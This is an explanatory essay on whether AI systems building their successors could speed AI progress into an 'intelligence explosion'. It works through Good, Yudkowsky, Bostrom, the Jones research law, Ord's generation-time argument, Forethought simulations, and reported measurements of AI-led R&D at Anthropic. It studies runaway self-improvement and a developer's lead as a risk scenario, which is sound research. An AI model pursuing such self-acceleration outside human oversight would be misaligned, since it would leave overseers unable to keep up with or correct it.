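# Returns to computing and research effort in recursive self-improvement, and what a lead between AI developers is worth

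## AI that helps build AI, and what a developer can invest in

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for most of its history, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models to help develop the next ones. Two practical questions are whether this speeds up AI progress and whether the developer that does it first, or fastest, pulls away from its rivals. Both answers depend on how much further progress each unit of computing power and research effort produces.

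### Good's argument and the gap in it

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to make another invention.

Even if every machine can design a better one, as Good said, an intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow. Suppose a machine scores 100 for design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. The next two score 115 and 117.5, and each later gain is also half the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but none ever scores above 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the objection more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that there may be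 no explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input to research runs short.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the gap as a question about investment. He asked how much more cognitive work results when AI's cognitive work goes into improving AI, and called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. Physicists describe a reactor by a number k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If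 the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the process therefore depends on both the return from each round and the length of a round. For AI, rewriting software is a much shorter round than building a chip factory.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes, which have different implications for a developer with a lead. In the first, returns fall so steeply that each tenfold increase in work adds only the same fixed gain. Millions of copies of a brilliant researcher would then achieve little more than one copy, and self-improvement would stall. In the second, AI gets roughly the same returns from reinvesting its discoveries as the world economy already does, so growth speeds up gradually and no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the total. In the third, returns are high and each round of improvement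 is short. The first system to sustain both would improve vastly in a short time, and rivals would have little chance to respond. Yudkowsky defended this third view, partly on evidence from human evolution.

### What a developer can buy

The three investments Yudkowsky listed were more computing power, faster computers and better algorithms. The first two are hardware purchases. A developer can buy more chips or wait for faster ones, for which it depends largely on other companies.

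Better algorithms turn computing into a capable model more efficiently. The usual measure, algorithmic efficiency, is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method halves the computing needed, efficiency doubles, which helps the developer reach that level as much as owning twice the chips would. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a simple yardstick. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700.

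A developer can also add researchers. Until recently it had to hire people, but now it can also run more copies of its own model, which requires chips rather than salaries. When the model improves, so does every copy. Cognitive investment means all research work, by people or by AI, that goes into improving AI. Training also needs data, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate input that might or might not run short.

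These purchases compete for the same money. Yudkowsky points out that a rational investor puts its resources where it expects the highest return and looks for a way around any obstacle. A developer that cannot get enough chips will therefore spend more on algorithms, and one that has run out of good ideas may buy chips instead.

A developer's chips have three competing uses. Training compute is for producing the models that the developer will release. Experimental compute is for testing research ideas, often on smaller models, before the developer commits to a full training run. Inference compute is for running finished models, including those that answer customers and those that work as AI researchers.

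A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips. It uses 50,000 to train its next model, 30,000 to run experiments and 20,000 to run AI researchers. If it moves 10,000 chips from experiments to AI researchers, it will have 50% more AI researchers, but each will have less than half as much compute for experiments as before (the ratio of experiment chips to researcher chips falls from 1.5 to about 0.67). Research will speed up only if the extra thinking can make up for the lost experiments.

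### Growth, elasticity and diminishing returns

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. Something that grows 10 per cent a month goes from 100 to 110, then to 121, and reaches about 314 after a year. Its doubling time is a little over seven months, however large the quantity becomes. The 700-fold gain on the GPT-2 yardstick is between nine and ten doublings in seven years, or one about every nine months if the pace was even. That is very fast, but exponential progress accelerates only when the doubling time shrinks.

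Elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more experimental compute produces 0.5 per cent more research output, the elasticity is 0.5. At that elasticity, doubling the compute raises output by 41 per cent, and doubling the output takes four times the compute.

Research can show diminishing returns in two ways. First, doubling the number of researchers can less than double their output. If ten researchers find ten improvements a month and twenty find sixteen, because some duplicate each other's work, the second ten have added only six. Second, improvements can get harder to find over time, since researchers tend to find the easy ones first. If one doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 100 researcher-years, the next 150 and the one after that 225, a team of 100 needs 12 months, then 18, then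 27, and progress slows.

Now replace the people with 100 AI researchers of equal skill, and let each doubling of efficiency allow the same chips to run twice as many of them. The second doubling still takes 150 researcher-years, but 200 AI researchers share the work and finish in nine months. The third takes 400 of them under seven months. Progress accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. But if each doubling had required three times the work of the one before, instead of one and a half times, the same growing workforce would have needed 12, 18 and 27 months, exactly like the human team. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not refute Good, and automation alone does not rescue him. What matters is whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research. (The example leaves out duplicated work, and it ignores the chips that all those researchers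 would need for experiments.)

### Help, automation, acceleration and explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" for several different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim is that AI helps with research. It is true whether AI helps a little or a lot, and it is little guide to the pace of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the extent of automation from its effects on progress and proposes separate measurements for each. It warns that most existing data consists of scores on capability tests, which may not reflect how much real research AI does or what effects that has.

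Full automation means that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from "automatability", the point at which AI could make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, for the same cost. A company could pass that point and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for something close to full automation, a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor.

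Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising with no increase in outside inputs such as people or chips. The definition holds outside inputs fixed because a developer that doubles its chips and staff every year may speed up for that reason alone. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, as the case of tripling difficulty shows. Acceleration can also happen without full automation, if AI's contribution to a partly human team rises fast enough. It can be temporary, ending when some input runs short.

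Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean growth to infinity in finite time, which is a stronger condition than acceleration. In the example where the doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, each takes three quarters as long as the last, so the endless series fits into 48 months. Growth can accelerate forever without meeting that condition. If the doublings took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by one, two, three, four and so on), the growth rate would keep rising, but the total time would grow without limit, so efficiency would be finite on every date. No real machine is infinitely capable, so a model that predicts infinity on some date must stop being accurate before that date. Many writers use "explosion" more loosely. For instance, a "software intelligence explosion" usually means self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

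### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic says AI already does a large part of its research and development. According to figures the company published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026). "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 per cent of the work, but is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Laboratories have no standard method for producing such figures, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share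 of newly merged code at over 80 per cent in May 2026. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On one fixed exercise, making the training code for a small model run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Choosing which problems to work on is still mostly a human job. OpenAI makes the vaguer claim that it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026).

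Those figures don't measure how much faster the models improve as a result. The one outside estimate of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff thought they worked up to 12 times as fast with the newest model, because speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the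 same amount.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. At the low end there is hardly any acceleration to explain. Even a true doubling of pace would not show that the acceleration sustains itself, and Cunningham and colleagues, using a rough calculation, doubt that it does yet.

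Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently believes it knows something about using AI in research that its rivals do not, and that they could copy it if they learned it.

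## The equation that decides whether progress speeds up

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of AI progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so a system with twice the recalcitrance improves half as fast under the same effort. People and AI both supply this effort. Bostrom was especially interested in what happens once AI supplies most of it, because each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next one.

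Suppose AI does all the work, and its optimization power is proportional to its level of ability. It starts at level 1 and is improving at a rate of one level a year. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. The system reaches level 2.7 after one year and 7.4 after two.
- If recalcitrance rises as the square root of the level, growth is slower than exponential. The system reaches 2.25 after one year, 4 after two and 9 after four.
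- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the level, it cancels out the extra effort, and the system gains one level a year forever.
- If recalcitrance halves every time the level doubles, growth is explosive. The system reaches level 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half, and the equation gives infinity at twelve months.

Bostrom's equation is hard to dispute because it is nearly a definition. If a team works twice as hard and gets the same improvement, recalcitrance must have doubled. To predict anything, we also need a rule for how recalcitrance changes as AI gets better, and most of the recent models use one from economics.

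### The Jones law

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a law for how research produces new technology. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, as does the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, the law is:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The rate of progress is how much A rises per unit of time, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive researchers are.

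The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only 52 per cent more progress.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of progress into a percentage growth rate:

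growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's rate of improvement falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles, so every doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before.

In Bostrom's terms, L^λ is the optimization power and everything else in the law is the inverse of recalcitrance. When β is between 0 and 1, recalcitrance falls as A rises, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Each extra *unit* of efficiency gets easier to add, while each extra *per cent* gets harder.

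For any β above zero, then, a fixed team's percentage growth slows down. Jones's explanation for why technology has nonetheless grown steadily is that the number of researchers kept growing. Growth is steady when L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the returns parameter:

r = λ/β

The ratio r, which is λ divided by β, gives the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, so a research workforce that grows 10 per cent a year raises efficiency by about 12 per cent a year. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains why the input has to be cumulative. A company that doubles its research staff overnight doesn't have better technology the next morning, because its technology depends on all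 the research done so far.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. As in the earlier example with 100 AI researchers, the workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, so L = C × A. Putting this into the Jones law gives:

rate of progress = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are both fixed, we can combine them into a single constant k:

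rate of progress = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

This p is the feedback exponent. If it is 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, and if it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating on its own.

The value of p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, because λ − β is above zero exactly when λ/β is above 1. The two numbers are still different (an r of 1.2 goes with a p of 1.1 in the example above), and they are easy to confuse because Ord uses the letter r for what is called p here.

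Cunningham and colleagues interpret the exponent as the sum of two feedback loops. The first, 1 − β, is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which was present even when people did all the research. Automation adds the second, λ, because better algorithms now enlarge the research workforce. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

The substitution L = C × A makes strong assumptions. It leaves no work for people and ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments. Later sections relax both assumptions. It also treats every algorithmic improvement as if it let the company run more AI researchers, although many improvements make training cheaper or models smarter instead. To account for this, Davidson and colleagues count software as having doubled whenever an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would.

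Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and, strictly speaking, does not include intelligence. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably do some of both. But the model could also overstate progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could accelerate without capabilities accelerating, if each further gain in efficiency adds less to what AI systems can do.

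### How the doubling times change

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes four months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) and divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor.

If r is 1.2, then β is 0.5 and the factor is 2^0.1, or about 1.07. Each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.7, then 3.5. The whole infinite series takes 4 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 60 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes 19 per cent less time than the one before, and the series takes about 21 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

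| r | β | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 11% longer | 67 months | 256 months | no end |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | the same | 40 months | 80 months | no end |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 30 months | 45 months | 60 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 19 months | 21 months | 21 months |

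Ten doublings is roughly a thousandfold gain. At an r of 1.2 this takes 30 months, compared with 40 if progress didn't accelerate. That difference is fairly modest, given that the equation goes to infinity two and a half years after the thousandfold gain. At an r of 0.8 progress slows down, but a company would still get its thousandfold gain in under six years.

It is also very hard to tell early on whether r is above or below 1. If r is 1.1, the first three doublings take 11.6 months. If r is 0.9, they take 12.6 months. After a year the two companies would look almost the same, but the first would be on course to reach infinity in about nine years, while the second would be gradually slowing down. Ord warns more generally that small differences near the borderline have enormous consequences, and that our measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy.

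### Why nobody expects the infinity

Ord isn't sure anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Researchers use the equation to describe part of the process, much as exponential growth often describes the start of something that later levels off.

Davidson and colleagues likewise describe acceleration as one part of an S-curve, using world population as their example. The population was about 200 million in the year 0, and its next five doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They attribute the pattern to returns above 1. In their account, twice as many people could farm twice as much land and also come up with better ways of farming it. A curve with a vertical asymptote fits those figures much better than an exponential does, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

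AI software running on fixed chips could level off for several reasons. There is presumably a best possible algorithm for any given chip, and the best possible neural network may fall well short of it. The training data may lack information about some fields. Progress might also stall much earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord concludes that an intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence, and that two explosions needn't stop at the same level.

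### How many years of progress in one

If the acceleration will eventually end, the amount of progress before then matters more. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this amount with a simulation in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford.

Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed after that, so all further progress comes from software. Three uncertain quantities then determine the result:

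- The initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. The range is 2 to 32 times the recent pace. This is far less than the 900-fold increase in thinking, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips for experiments.
- The returns parameter r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a middle value of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software. Returns get worse as software approaches those limits, so the acceleration eventually reverses.

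The simulation draws many random combinations of the three parameters. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

A "year of progress" here means a year of combined progress in chips and software at the recent rate. The simulation assumes that software accounts for about half of that progress, so software alone has to advance by six years at its usual rate to match three years of the total.

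Progress could pass the three-year mark without self-sustaining acceleration, so the 60 per cent figure is not the probability of such acceleration. Suppose the AI researchers make software improve eight times as fast from the first day, and the pace never rises again. Software would make eight years of its usual progress in the first year, equivalent to four years of total progress. That exceeds three years by enough that the pace could even fall slightly during the year. Reaching ten years from the same starting point would require the pace to keep rising.

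The distance to the limits is the least certain of the three inputs. The estimate came from asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become, then asking others to review the answers. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author agreed that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The 20 per cent figure may therefore be too low, though it rests on guesswork either way.

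### Faster than exponential, without the infinity

In every model so far, the rate of progress is A raised to some power. With such an equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this results from the choice of equation and isn't true of accelerating growth in general.

He allows the rate of progress to depend on A in any way at all, and writes it f(A). To find out when A reaches a given level, we can add up the time that each small gain takes. This works like a journey: the time for each short stretch is its length divided by the speed. The time to get from the starting level, A₀, all the way to infinity is therefore:

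∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A goes to infinity at a definite date, and its graph has a vertical asymptote there. Mathematicians call this a singularity. (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophy paper, uses the word more loosely, for accelerating growth that brings about a discontinuity in human history.) If the integral is infinite, A stays finite on every date, no matter how fast it grows.

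We can check this against Bostrom's equation. When recalcitrance halves with each doubling, f(A) is A², and the integral of 1/f(A) from 1 to infinity is exactly 1, which is the twelve months we found earlier. When recalcitrance is constant, f(A) is A, and the integral from 1 to any level is the logarithm of that level. The logarithm grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

If f(A) = A × log(A), the percentage growth rate is log(A), which keeps rising, so growth is faster than any exponential. But there is no singularity, because the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log(A)), which also rises without limit, though very slowly. A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, at equal intervals of time, and continue that way forever.

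Ord thinks AI research could plausibly follow this rule if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from each other's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the same argument in 2003. But raising log(A) to a power only slightly above 1 brings the singularity back, and duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find would easily push growth below this level. Ord admits that the result would be little more than an interesting footnote on its own.

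### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord's second result matters more. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain in efficiency immediately produced more researchers. In practice AI researchers find some improvements, the company trains a new model that uses them, and only then does the new model get to work. Ord calls the time that one such round takes the *generation time*, a term that already exists for populations and for nuclear chain reactions. (It was the length of a round that kept Yudkowsky's example, the Chicago reactor, slow.)

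Suppose, for example, that each round takes three months and adds A² to the current level, A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after fifteen months. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after only three months, but the version with rounds never does, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each one adds a finite amount. As long as rounds have some minimum length, there can't be a singularity, however steep the rule is.

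Now suppose that each round adds 1 to the level but takes half as long as the round before. The first takes 3 months, the second 1.5, the third 0.75, and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit within six months, so the level passes every finite number in that time, even though no round adds more than the first.

Ord proves that a singularity needs both infinitely many rounds within a finite time and gains that add up without limit. To fit into a finite time, the rounds have to get shorter quickly. Rounds that followed the earlier pattern of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months would shorten too slowly.

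A falling doubling time doesn't show whether rounds are getting shorter or each round is achieving more, and only shorter rounds can lead to a singularity. In the example with an r of 1.2, the 50th doubling would take about four days and the 100th about three hours. If training a new model still takes weeks, those doublings can't each feed into the next, and the equation no longer describes the process well.

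AI research contains many different loops, and the time a round takes varies hugely between them. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for better training methods, to seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself. The loops that take seconds affect only a small part of the system. An AI could keep redesigning its own tools, but without any change to the underlying model it would probably run out of useful improvements quite soon. In the longer loops, some minimum time probably has to pass before there is an improvement to build on.

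If generation times hit a floor and each round still raises A by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. In Ord's sketch of how this might go, progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. It becomes exponential again at a much faster machine pace, and finally levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

Ord says that none of this makes self-improvement safe. Even without a singularity, a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, and he also expects a wider gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. But in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

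### Does retraining stop the acceleration?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the closest thing to an answer to Ord's paper from the power-law modelers, although it appeared more than a year earlier. It looks at one part of the loop, the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model, and concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

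The argument is that a company can use a doubling of training efficiency to train either a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart model in half the time. On Forethought's median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company also has to halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling. The acceleration therefore needs about six doublings instead of five and takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining makes a much bigger difference if progress would otherwise have been very explosive. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company now needs two.

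A second calculation in the same note gives much longer delays. It assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, when training a model still takes 100 days and software is doubling about every month (roughly ten times today's pace). In a middle scenario, where software has to double three times before the pace doubles, software goes to infinity after five months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, the 16 months become ten. The first calculation gives shorter delays because it assumes that companies will have gradually shortened their training runs before full automation. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways of running a finished model, don't require retraining and would avoid the delay.

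Forethought's models are consistent with Ord's result. They go to infinity because training times in them can shrink towards zero, which Ord says a singularity requires. But Forethought also says that AI would hit some other limit first, and Ord doesn't think the modellers expect training times to fall forever. So there is little disagreement that training times have a floor, but nobody knows how low it is.

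Software could well reach its own ceiling before training times reach their floor. If one in every six doublings of efficiency goes into faster training, cutting a 100-day run to a single day takes about 40 doublings, or a trillionfold gain. If the acceleration is steeper, training times have to fall much sooner, and the floor is more likely to limit progress.

### What a measurement could show

A growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity. Suppose a company's monthly growth rate rises from 10 per cent to 20 and then to 30. In a power-law model, progress would be heading for a singularity, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A stays finite on every date. Whether there is a singularity depends on what happens at every higher level of A, and a measurement only covers the levels that AI has already reached. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent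 above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against. He would like AI companies to report their generation times as well, especially for the main stages of training.

Whether AI progress counts as "accelerating" can also depend on which of two reasonable scales we use. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A singularity is more robust to the choice of scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

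Even so, some measures can go to infinity without anything very dramatic happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when its accuracy on some set of tasks reaches 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's "time horizon", a popular measure based on the length of tasks an AI can complete reliably, is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it could still be worse than people at things the test leaves out, such as learning from a few examples.

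## Estimates of the returns to research effort

Fully automated research would accelerate on a fixed supply of chips only if the returns parameter, r, is above 1. Nobody can observe this directly yet, so researchers estimate r from how much progress past research has produced. Early arguments relied on loose historical comparisons. More recently, researchers have calculated r from data on software, and their estimates fall both above and below 1.

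### Brains, chess and chips

Yudkowsky had no measurements of AI research in 2013, so he looked at other processes that had turned effort into intelligence or computing power, starting with human evolution. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. If each improvement to the brain had required ten times as much natural selection as the one before, the later stage should have taken far longer than the earlier one. He concluded that the returns to selection had not diminished much, if at all. He argued that an AI improving itself would make the same kind of progress at an accelerating rate, because its growing intelligence would take the place of the constant pressure of selection.

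Yudkowsky made a similar argument from brain size. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were of little benefit, selection would favour the lower energy use and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so better brain "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more useful. He admitted that this tells us very little about the size of the return, since most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably in how their brains work.

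Yudkowsky also anticipated the main objections. Three named fossils don't show that the brain improved equally in each interval. Selection may also have shifted towards brains once hominids competed mainly by outthinking each other, in which case the later period contained much more effort per million years. He accepted that this shift was likely, but argued that returns can't have fallen very far, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. One that raises fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of doing so. He conceded that small gains in intelligence could have brought disproportionate reproductive rewards, for example if everyone preferred the cleverest mate, whereas an AI would get no such bonus. More fundamentally, neither selection on brains nor intelligence has a usable unit here, so the fossil record can't distinguish an r of 0.8 from an r of 1.5.

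In computer chess, giving a fixed program exponentially more computing raises its Elo rating only linearly, as a sceptic about self-improvement would expect. Better programs brought much larger gains, even with less computing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion operations a second. A player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95 per cent against the weaker opponent. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that better algorithms can matter more than better hardware, but the comparison omits the work needed to develop the algorithms. He thought the programmers' effort was small compared with that of the chip maker Intel, but did not estimate how fast it had grown, and r depends on that growth.

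Yudkowsky made an argument from Moore's law that he called "fully naive". If computers double in speed every 18 months under human researchers, then researchers who run on those computers should need 18 months for the next doubling, then 9, then 4.5, and speed should reach infinity after 36 months. He didn't believe the date but thought the direction was right. The economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent, objected to this way of forecasting because nobody had measured the "difficulty" of chip design or the "knowledge" that overcame it. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had already worked on familiar cases. His own comparison with earlier transitions, such as those to farming and industry, suggested an economy that would double every week to month. Yudkowsky replied that a trend measured under human engineers might not hold under different ones, and that everyone who reasons from precedents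 seems to pick a different precedent.

There is also a more specific flaw. The 36-month calculation assumes that a research team of constant size could have kept Moore's law going, which amounts to setting β to zero. Yudkowsky's own evidence includes Intel's exponentially growing spending on research and factories. Correcting for this doesn't necessarily reverse his conclusion, though, because he also notes that computing power doubled faster than the spending did. Suppose it doubled four times for each doubling of research input, so that r is 4. If λ is 1, the doublings take 18, 10.7 and 6.4 months, and infinity arrives after 44 months instead of 36. (This still ignores the time it takes to build a chip factory.)

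### What "ideas get harder to find" leaves open

The standard evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as showing that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI research has also used up some easy gains that can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

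The evidence shows that β is above zero but not that it is greater than λ, so it is not enough to conclude that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. In the chip example, β is 0.25 and λ is 1, so the industry has both falling research productivity and high returns.

Human data may also be a poor guide to λ. Yudkowsky noted that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, while one measure of American productivity growth fell from 0.75 per cent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 per cent afterwards. He suspected that social factors reduce the average scientist's contribution about as fast as the number of scientists grows. If he is right, part of the apparent decline in returns to research comes from the way people work together. AI researchers might coordinate better than people do, or they might duplicate each other's work even more, since many of them would be copies of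 one model.

### Calculating r from two growth rates

Most estimates of r use a simple ratio:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Under the Jones law, this ratio equals λ/β if growth is steady, so there is no need to estimate λ and β separately.

The growth rates have to be logarithmic. A quantity that doubles every year has a rate of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and one that triples every year has a rate of 1.10.

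Tadepalli provides a case that is easy to work by hand. For research input, he uses the number of people at leading AI companies. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and another estimate, covering AI laboratories more broadly, gives 2.4-fold. He settles on a logarithmic rate of 0.86. For efficiency, he combines four estimates:

- The computing needed to run a language model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.22-fold a year, according to price data adjusted for cheaper hardware. The logarithm of 3.22 is 1.17.
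- The computing needed for pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months at a fixed level of performance. That is 1.43 halvings a year, and 1.43 × 0.69 is 0.99.
- The computing needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, which gives 0.92.
- The part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on the scale of training was only 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 0.09 a year.

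The cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support, so Tadepalli gives that estimate half the weight and each of the others a sixth. The weighted average is 0.92:

r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

At this value of r, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Fully automated research needs slightly more than a twofold gain to accelerate, so this gain would be just enough. But the 95 per cent range for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and r is above 1 in only 56 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations.

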